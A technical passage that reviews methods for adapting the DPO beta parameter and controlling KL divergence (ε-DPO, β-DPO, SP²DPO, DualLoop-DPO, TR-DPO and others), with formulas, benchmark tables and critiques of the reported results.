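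$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=1} = \Delta - (K_w - K_l)$$

where K_w and K_l are the sums of the next-token KLs over the chosen and rejected responses. In the example, this is 6 − (15 − 5) = −4. If both responses had the same K, the test would reduce to the sign of the margin, and this pair would get the lower beta.

A longer response usually has a larger K, so ε-DPO probably tends to raise beta when the chosen response is the longer one. The four example pairs that Lee and colleagues print all fit this pattern, but four are too few to establish it.

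### What ε-DPO gains, and at what divergence

Lee and colleagues trained two instruction models for one epoch on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives results as percentages, which for AlpacaEval 2 are length-corrected win rates.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 |
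| Llama-3-8B, ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 |

The AlpacaEval 2 gains of 8.8 and 6.1 points are too large to be sampling noise. They may partly reflect tuning, because Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper but searched over four learning rates and three values of ε for their own method. For β-DPO on Llama-3, they cite the original score of 43.4. Their method's 3-point lead over that score is less certain because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

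Lee and colleagues also measured the forward KL of Llama-3 five times per epoch. With a larger ε, the KL and the win rate rose faster, but the win rate was lower at the start. They suspect that the logit mixing is unreliable early on, when the trained model is still far from the optimum for its beta.

A separate sweep measured win rate and KL for Gemma-2-2B models trained on Anthropic's comparisons at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. ε-DPO also reached a given win rate at a lower KL than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training.

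An ε of 0.01 changes a pair's beta by only 1 percent, which seems too little to explain gains of this size. The starting value of beta can change much more over training, because each batch starts from the previous batch's average. One epoch over about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 updates. If 60 percent of pairs got the lower beta and 40 percent got the higher one throughout, beta would shrink by 0.2 percent per update, falling from 0.01 to 0.0039 by the end of the epoch.

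A falling beta would also explain why KL rises faster at a larger ε. In that case, much of ε-DPO's gain could come from a good schedule for one global beta rather than from the differences between pairs. A DPO run that follows the same average beta but gives every pair the same value at each step would test this, but Lee and colleagues don't report one.

### Opposite rules, similar gains

β-DPO raises beta when the implicit reward margin is large. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO does the opposite on average: in models trained with DPO at various betas, the pairs that would get a higher beta had smaller margins than the pairs that would get a lower one. They conclude that ε-DPO strengthens the training signal from confusing pairs, and they suspect that per-pair β-DPO failed because it weakens that signal.

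In both the β-DPO and ε-DPO papers, models train for one epoch, so each pair takes part in only one update, and its beta only sets the pair's weight in that update, βσ(−βΔ). On the standard reading, a larger beta means a smaller target margin, so β-DPO would restrain the model on clear pairs and ε-DPO would restrain it on confusing ones. That reading doesn't apply here because a pair's beta can't hold its margin at a target over many updates.

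Raising beta increases this weight when βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases it when βΔ is above that. β-DPO usually starts from a beta of 0.1 and ε-DPO from 0.01, so the same increase in beta can have opposite effects in the two methods. The table shows the effect of a 30 percent increase.

| Change in beta | Margin Δ | βΔ before the change | Change in the pair's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.13 | 5 | 0.5 | +18% |
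| 0.1 to 0.13 | 30 | 3 | −46% |
| 0.01 to 0.013 | 30 | 0.3 | +23% |

β-DPO and ε-DPO both lower the weight of clear pairs. β-DPO does so by raising beta when βΔ is large, and ε-DPO by lowering beta while βΔ is usually still small. For confusing pairs, β-DPO lowers the weight and ε-DPO raises it. Adam cancels the effect of a constant beta but not these differences, because its running averages can't adapt to a beta that changes with every batch or pair.

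In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and the chosen response offers little more than two Wikipedia links, so the label looks wrong. The margin is 88, so β-DPO would raise beta. Under the formula, raising beta from 0.1 at such a large margin would weaken the gradient, contrary to Lee and colleagues' objection that it would strengthen the gradient on a bad label.

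*ξ-DPO* uses the same weighting to explain why the best beta differed between low-gap and high-gap data. A larger beta strengthens the updates from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and nearly eliminates those from pairs it already separates well. High-gap data have many easily separated pairs, so nearly eliminating their updates helps. In low-gap data, most margins are close to zero, and a small beta makes these pairs contribute more evenly.

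Neither method's gains provide much evidence about which pairs should get the larger beta. In β-DPO, beta differs little between batches, and part of the improvement comes from filtering. ε-DPO hardly changes beta between pairs but may change it a great deal over the run. Reversing the sign of α in β-DPO, with the filter left on, would be a more direct test. Wu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 but reported no results for negative values.

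### Setting each pair's beta before training

He and colleagues avoid the model's own margins altogether. Their method, SP²DPO, asks other language models to judge each pair before training begins. A judge names the main difference between the two responses, such as safety, factual accuracy or style. It then rates the size of the difference and its own confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings sets beta:

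$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

A serious factual error with ratings of 0.8 and 0.9 gets a beta of 0.22, while a doubtful difference in style with ratings of 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.07. The formula doesn't use the category. In the default version, three models judge each pair with three prompts. The method takes the median of each model's ratings across the prompts, then averages the medians across the models. Rating the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs in the experiments takes about 540,000 model calls, but later runs on the same data can reuse the ratings.

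SP²DPO gives a larger beta to pairs with a large quality gap, as β-DPO is meant to do, but Wu and colleagues want cautious updates on such pairs, while He and colleagues want strong ones. Both effects occur, at different margins. A pair with β = 0.3 starts with far more weight than a pair with β = 0.03, but the weights are equal at a margin of about 10 nats, beyond which the pair with the smaller beta has more weight. The model therefore learns the clear pairs first, and the doubtful ones continue to affect it for longer.

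Setting beta separately for each pair is not equivalent to weighting each pair's loss, as He and colleagues prove. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 triples a pair's gradient at a margin of zero but roughly halves it at a margin of 10, whereas a constant weight would scale the gradient by the same factor at every margin.

The table compares length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The random version draws each pair's beta uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3. The tuned DPO column shows the win rate with the best of three fixed betas (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5).

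| Model | Before training | Random beta | SP²DPO, default | DPO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

The default version beat random betas on all three models, so the judgments seem to carry some useful information, but it didn't beat a tuned fixed beta on any of them. Some versions with a single judge beat tuned DPO, by 0.1 points on Qwen3 and 1.1 on Gemma-3. But He and colleagues picked the best version for each model by its score on the same benchmark, which favors the method with more versions to choose from. On a fourth model, Mistral-7B, even the best version trailed tuned DPO by 1.3 points.

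The fixed betas in this comparison start at 0.1, ten times the value that worked best in Mahadik and colleagues' main experiments. A wider search might have improved plain DPO's results further. SP²DPO's main advantage is that it can replace a separate beta search for each model, though it requires judging the data once.

### Changing the weights or the target instead

Two other methods leave beta alone and change how much each pair counts. Rho trains a separate reward model and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the reward difference h between the chosen and rejected responses. For most pairs the weight is

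$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. The intended effect is the same as that of a low beta on hard pairs and a high beta on easy ones.

On Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, the lead was only 2 to 11 points. Rho tuned beta for every method over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The part of the weighting that acts on small differences produced most of the gain. A version with only this part had a net win rate of 80 to 83 percent against the untrained model, compared with 42 to 45 percent for DPO.

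Rho attributes this gain to more aggressive learning from subtle preferences, but the formula suggests another cause. With c = 4, a pair with h = 1 has a weight of 1.34. A pair with h = −1, where the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher, has a weight of only 0.07, so the method nearly deletes it. On noisy human labels, that alone could account for much of the improvement. β-DPO also removes many pairs with doubtful labels, which may be why it came so close.

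Sun and colleagues take the opposite view and favor pairs with large implicit reward margins. Their method, γ-PO, subtracts a separate target γ_i from each pair's margin before applying the sigmoid. The target is larger for pairs with large margins, so the model keeps learning from them for longer, and smaller for pairs with small margins, because Sun and colleagues regard their labels as unreliable. Applied to DPO, the method raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.0 to 2.8 points on the four models in their comparison.

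Rho and Sun et al. thus disagree with each other in the same way as ε-DPO and β-DPO, but without changing beta. Whether a pair with a small margin deserves more weight probably depends on why the margin is small. The model can learn something new from two good answers that differ in a subtle but real way, but giving more weight to a mislabeled pair does harm. Both kinds of pair can have small margins, so the margin alone can't distinguish them.

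Rules for adjusting beta do not always transfer between tasks. *DynamicPO* (2026) trains recommendation models on the rejected items that are hardest to tell from the chosen one. Adding β-DPO's rule to that selection lowered performance by 0.32 percent, so *DynamicPO* computes a separate beta for each rejected item instead.

### Checking whether an adaptive beta helps

Of these methods, only ε-DPO comes with KL measurements. The main results for β-DPO, SP²DPO, Rho's weighting and γ-PO are all win rates. A higher win rate could mean that the method improved the model more at the same divergence, or only that it moved the model closer to the best divergence for its data, which a better fixed beta would also have done.

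A user can separate these explanations with a few additional runs from the same starting model:

- DPO with several fixed betas, including the average beta of the adaptive run.
- DPO that follows the adaptive run's average beta from update to update but gives every pair in a batch the same value.
- The adaptive method with its betas shuffled among the pairs of each batch.
- For β-DPO, the filter with a fixed beta.

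As in a beta sweep, everything else should stay the same. If the run with the average schedule does as well as the adaptive one, varying beta between pairs added nothing. If the shuffled run also does as well, the user can drop the per-pair rule and keep the schedule. The trainer should also log the smallest and largest beta in every batch, since the average would hide a negative or near-zero value.

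## Holding divergence to a target or moving the reference model

β-DPO, ε-DPO and SP²DPO set beta from margins, logits or a judge's ratings, and none of them aims for a particular divergence. A user who wants one could measure the KL during training and correct beta whenever the KL strays from a target. TR-DPO, a method from 2024, instead keeps beta fixed and moves the reference model, which lets the trained model drift further from its starting point.

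### KL controllers in reinforcement learning

Ziegler and colleagues built a controller for RLHF because runs with the same beta ended at different divergences. After each batch, it compares the measured KL with the target and adjusts beta in proportion to the error:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

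In one experiment the target was 8 nats. At a measured KL of 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip function cuts to 0.2, so beta rises by 2 percent. This is the most it can rise in one update, so doubling beta takes at least 35 updates. The style runs had about 1,950 updates, which left plenty of time for corrections.

Reinforcement learning suits such a controller. The model already generates new responses at every step, so measuring the KL takes almost no extra work. The training objective also contains a KL penalty on those responses, so raising beta pulls the model back toward the reference when it has drifted too far.

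Controllers of this kind are still in use. *Pixelis* (2026) keeps the per-token KL between 0.10 and 0.20 during reinforcement learning, using a version that also reacts to the accumulated error and its latest change. But in an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive KL penalty started to lose reward partway through, because the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

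### DualLoop-DPO

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, brings the idea to DPO. The method, DualLoop-DPO, has a slow loop that corrects a base value of beta and a fast loop that raises beta on batches where the model is uncertain:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\mathrm{base}}\exp\left(\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{ema}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}\right), \qquad \beta = \beta_{\mathrm{base}}\,(1+\lambda H)$$

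Here KL_ema is a running average that gives the newest measurement a weight of 0.1, and H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of uncertainty. By default, the target is 0.04, the base value starts at 0.1, η is 0.01 and λ is 4. The base value doesn't change while the average is within 10 percent of the target, and it always stays between 0.05 and 2.0.

Suppose the running average is 0.050 and a new batch has a KL of 0.090. The average becomes 0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1 × 0.090 = 0.054, which is 35 percent above the target. The base value rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(0.01 × 0.35) = 0.10035. If the batch entropy is 0.5, the DPO loss uses a beta of 0.10035 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.30.

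In this update the slow loop changes beta by a third of a percent, and the fast loop triples it. If the KL stayed 35 percent too high for all 120 updates of Chai's runs, the base value would reach only 0.15. So most of the variation in beta comes from the fast loop, which doesn't depend on the KL.

Chai doesn't specify which responses the KL is measured on, or whether 0.04 is a value per token or per response. A per-token target would allow 12 nats of divergence over a 300-token response, while a per-response target would allow almost none. In either case, a KL computed from the chosen and rejected responses in the batch would not estimate reverse KL.

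### Results from 300 preference pairs

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs for 120 updates of four pairs each, with one random seed. The comparison models used a fixed beta or one that followed a preset schedule. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged responses to 200 prompts from each of four sources. The table gives DualLoop-DPO's win rates in percent.

| Prompts | Against fixed beta | Against scheduled beta | Against the starting model |
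|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 86.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| Sycophancy-Eval | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Anthropic's comparisons, judged on safety | 83.3 | 79.8 | 30.5 |

These gains are very large for such a short run, and some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. In a preliminary test on 50 prompts, the model with a fixed beta of 0.2 beat the starting model 92 percent of the time according to one judge and 84 percent according to the other. If DualLoop-DPO beats that model 86 percent of the time, its win rate against the starting model should be about 98 percent under the Bradley-Terry model, but the measured rate was 87 percent.

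The judges also disagreed about how DualLoop-DPO compares with other adaptive methods. GPT-4o-mini preferred it to β-DPO and ε-DPO in 91 percent of cases, but Gemini in only 64 percent. The setup was a poor test of both of those methods. With four pairs in a batch, β-DPO's batch average is close to a per-pair beta, which failed in the original β-DPO experiments. ε-DPO changes beta by at most about 1 percent per update, so beta had little time to change.

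The fixed-beta baseline may have been weak too. Chai tried only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 did best. If the entropy ranges from 0 to 1, DualLoop-DPO can start with a beta of 0.5, so a fixed beta of 0.5 belongs in the comparison.

Chai reports no KL values, so we can't check directly whether the controller held its target of 0.04, but one ablation suggests it didn't. Removing the limits on the base value lowered the win rate from 86 to 80 percent, and the limits can affect the result only if the base value reaches one of them. Within 120 updates, the base value can fall from 0.1 to the lower limit of 0.05 only if the smoothed KL averages less than about 0.017 on the way, and it can rise to the upper limit of 2.0 only if the average is above 0.14. So either the 6-point difference is noise, or the KL was far from its target for much of the run.

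At best, these experiments suggest that varying beta can help in a very small run. They are not evidence that a controller can hold the KL divergence of a DPO run at a chosen value.

### Whether raising beta corrects the drift

The slow loop also conflicts with Chai's own account of beta. Chai writes that a high beta amplifies the gradients and causes excessive drift, yet the loop raises beta when the KL is too high. If the account were right throughout a run, each correction would add drift and trigger another, until the base value reached its upper limit. Likewise, if the KL were below the target, the loop would lower beta and slow the drift further.

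The loop adjusts beta in the right direction for the exact optimum, where the KL is at most the gain in reward divided by beta. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this bound to argue that preference training near the reference preserves most of the knowledge a model stored earlier. During training, however, raising beta increases a pair's weight until βΔ reaches about 1.28, and many pairs may never reach that value in a run of 120 updates. With plain SGD, the loop could therefore make the drift worse. Adam would cancel much of the increase in weight because the slow loop changes beta gradually. That leaves mainly the saturation effect, which reduces drift as beta rises.

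Even when it adjusts beta in the right direction, a controller has less control over divergence in DPO than in reinforcement learning, because every DPO pair pushes its own margin up at any beta. Raising beta can slow that push but doesn't pull the model back toward the reference, so the safest remedy after an overshoot is to return to an earlier checkpoint. IPO would suit a controller somewhat better because its loss can also push margins down.

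*LSC-DPO* uses feedback on beta to hold the batch-average implicit reward margin at a target, so that the sigmoid factor in the gradient doesn't shrink. When the margin is above the target, the controller lowers beta. With a target of 1, beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the average Δ grows from 10 to 100. A KL controller would typically raise beta here. *LSC-DPO* therefore removes DPO's main limit on drift, and its users have to limit drift in some other way.

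### How TR-DPO moves the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference model follow the trained one. TR-DPO, short for trust-region DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the trained model's weights into the reference every τ training steps. The soft update mixes the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

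With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, soft updates lengthened training by 4 percent and hard updates by 3 percent. The same rules work for IPO and KTO, another loss that compares a model with a reference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues justify the method with the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. With s = −βΔ, the matrix of second derivatives is

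$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s + \sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^{\top}\right]$$

Before training, σ(s) is 0.5 and σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) is 0.25. At β = 0.05 and a margin Δ of 100, both are about 0.007, so the loss is nearly flat. DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse, so probability keeps shifting to responses outside the data. Copying the trained model into the reference resets Δ to zero and restores the curvature.

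The TR-DPO paper tested the idea in the small decision tree that Rafailov and colleagues had used, with 100 random seeds. DPO again moved some probability to sequences outside the preference pair, but under TR-DPO those sequences lost probability and the chosen sequence gained it.

The results show that moving the reference model can help, but not that curvature is the reason. A smaller beta also keeps σ(s) near 0.5, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, yet small betas produce the worst over-optimization. The curvature argument is weaker for IPO, because one of its two curvature terms doesn't shrink as the margin approaches its target. But IPO gained more from a moving reference than DPO did in their main chat experiment.

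### Drift that the loss does not register

At the exact optimum, replacing the reference has the same effect as lowering beta. Suppose training reaches the optimum in each round, and the user then copies the model into the reference and trains again on the same preferences. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, so after n rounds

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

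where π₀ is the original model. This is the optimum for a beta of β/n. In the earlier color example, where "blue" starts at a probability of 0.5, three rounds at β = 1 give:

| Round | Probability of "blue" | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The model moves further from the original in every round, while the divergence from its current reference shrinks. The log-ratio against the original model is the sum of the log-ratios from all rounds, but the DPO loss contains only the latest one. Every hard update resets the logged margins to zero, along with any estimate of forward KL based on "rewards/chosen". To measure the total drift, the user must save a copy of the original model and score new responses with it.

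*FABSVer* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models for mathematical reasoning, deliberately applies the same reset. When the reward and the KL stop rising, it replaces the reference model with the current model. This sets the measured KL to zero and, in the paper's terms, releases the KL budget.

### How well TR-DPO worked

Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Pythia models at β = 0.05 for one epoch and had GPT-4 compare TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts per test. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

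| Model and data | Soft update, α = 0.6 | Hard update, τ = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, Anthropic dialogues | 42.4 to 32.4 | 39.8 to 36.8 |
| 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 46.4 to 41.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B, Anthropic dialogues | 35.0 to 40.6 | 39.6 to 37.4 |
| 6.9B, Reddit summaries | 40.0 to 47.8 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B, Anthropic dialogues | 40.0 to 36.0 | 39.4 to 34.2 |
| 12B, Reddit summaries | 43.8 to 45.0 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

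The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these results are compatible with no effect. The soft update lost three of its six comparisons. The hard update won five, but it is very unlikely to have caused the results on the Reddit data. One epoch of that data has 73,396 pairs in batches of 128, or about 573 updates, so the run replaced its reference model only once, at update 512. Because the learning rate decayed linearly, the updates after that made up only about 1.4 percent of the learning rate summed over the run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's 8.4-point lead, which the paper's introduction highlights, comes from such a run.

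Replacing the reference model too often made results worse. On the Anthropic dialogues, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost 51.0 percent of comparisons with DPO and won 29.6 percent at τ = 64, but tied with DPO at τ = 128.

The results for Llama-3-8B are stronger. A model fine-tuned from the base version and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback has a length-corrected win rate of 18.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Soft updates with α = 0.8 raised this to 27.3 percent and hard updates with τ = 32 to 27.7, with standard errors of 0.8 points. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 15.9 to between 20 and 21 percent. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper and chose the values of α and τ that worked best for DPO in their own search on AlpacaEval 2, so the gains on that benchmark are probably somewhat inflated.

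In that search, the score rose as replacements became more frequent, from 20.3 percent at τ = 256 to 27.7 at τ = 32, then fell to 26.4 at τ = 16. That pattern would also appear if the DPO baseline had moved too little from the reference model. A smaller beta, a higher learning rate or a second epoch might have achieved part of the gain, but the KL measurements cover only Pythia-2.8B, so they can't confirm this.

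Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the soft update as happening after every training step. At α = 0.1, the reference would then trail a steadily moving model by about 10 steps, roughly the same lag as with hard updates at τ = 16 to 32. But α = 0.1 scored 17.2 percent, close to ordinary DPO, so the experiments may have applied the soft update less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as averaging the weights once every set number of steps. Anyone who copies a published α should also check how often the update was applied.

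### Quality at equal divergence

TR-DPO can score higher than DPO at the same KL from the original model, which suggests that moving the reference does more than loosen the constraint. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the two methods at several betas, using Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic dialogues. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness and harmlessness. The methods scored about the same at a low KL, but as KL increased, DPO's scores fell earlier and TR-DPO reached a higher peak.

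TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL as DPO at β = 0.01. With τ = 512, the TR-DPO runs replaced the reference model twice, and the formula for the exact optimum predicts that the resulting three rounds at β = 0.03 would match one round at β = 0.01. The match may be partly luck, since real rounds stop short of their optimum. At that shared KL, TR-DPO scored clearly better than DPO and gave both the chosen and the rejected responses higher probabilities, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data.

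Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they included TR-DPO in their Gemma-2-2B sweep over four betas. They used PairRM, a small model that ranks responses, to compare the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO and ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL.

The settings may explain some of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues used τ = 128, the interval at which TR-DPO had only tied with DPO on the same dialogues in the earlier study. But they used the recommended α of 0.6 for the soft version, and it did no better. The two studies also used different models, judges and prompts, and in each, the team's own method came out ahead. It is therefore unclear whether TR-DPO improves quality at a given KL, but in both studies it increased the KL at a given beta.

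Lee and colleagues also compared published scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

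Of the trained models in the table, Lee and colleagues ran only ε-DPO themselves and copied the other scores from earlier papers. Such scores can differ for reasons unrelated to training. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues list 19.1 percent on Arena-Hard for the same starting model, rather than 22.3. That 3.2-point difference is as large as most of the differences between the trained models.

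The ranking also depends on the length correction. TR-DPO has the highest raw win rate, but the correction lowers it by 3 to 4 points and raises DPO's by 2, probably because TR-DPO's answers are longer. ε-DPO leads on both length-corrected win rate and Arena-Hard. β-DPO and the two versions of TR-DPO are too close to rank.

### Setting an actual limit on the KL

To limit divergence directly, training needs a KL penalty on the model's own responses, as in PPO. *C2-DPO* shows that the DPO loss also follows from an optimization problem that restricts the KL only on responses in the training data. A controller that adjusts beta therefore can't directly limit divergence on other responses, even if it measures the KL correctly. HyPO, the method by Song and colleagues, adds the missing penalty to DPO. A controller like Ziegler's could adjust the weight of that penalty instead of beta, but this requires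 generating responses during training.

Without such a penalty, the user can still measure the KL at each checkpoint and stop training when it reaches the limit. This works with any of the adaptive methods, and it matters most for TR-DPO and LSC-DPO, which keep renewing the push away from the original model. With TR-DPO, the user has to measure this KL from the saved original model. Freezing the reference once the KL reaches the limit isn't enough, because training then continues as ordinary DPO from a margin near zero, which can carry the model well past the limit.
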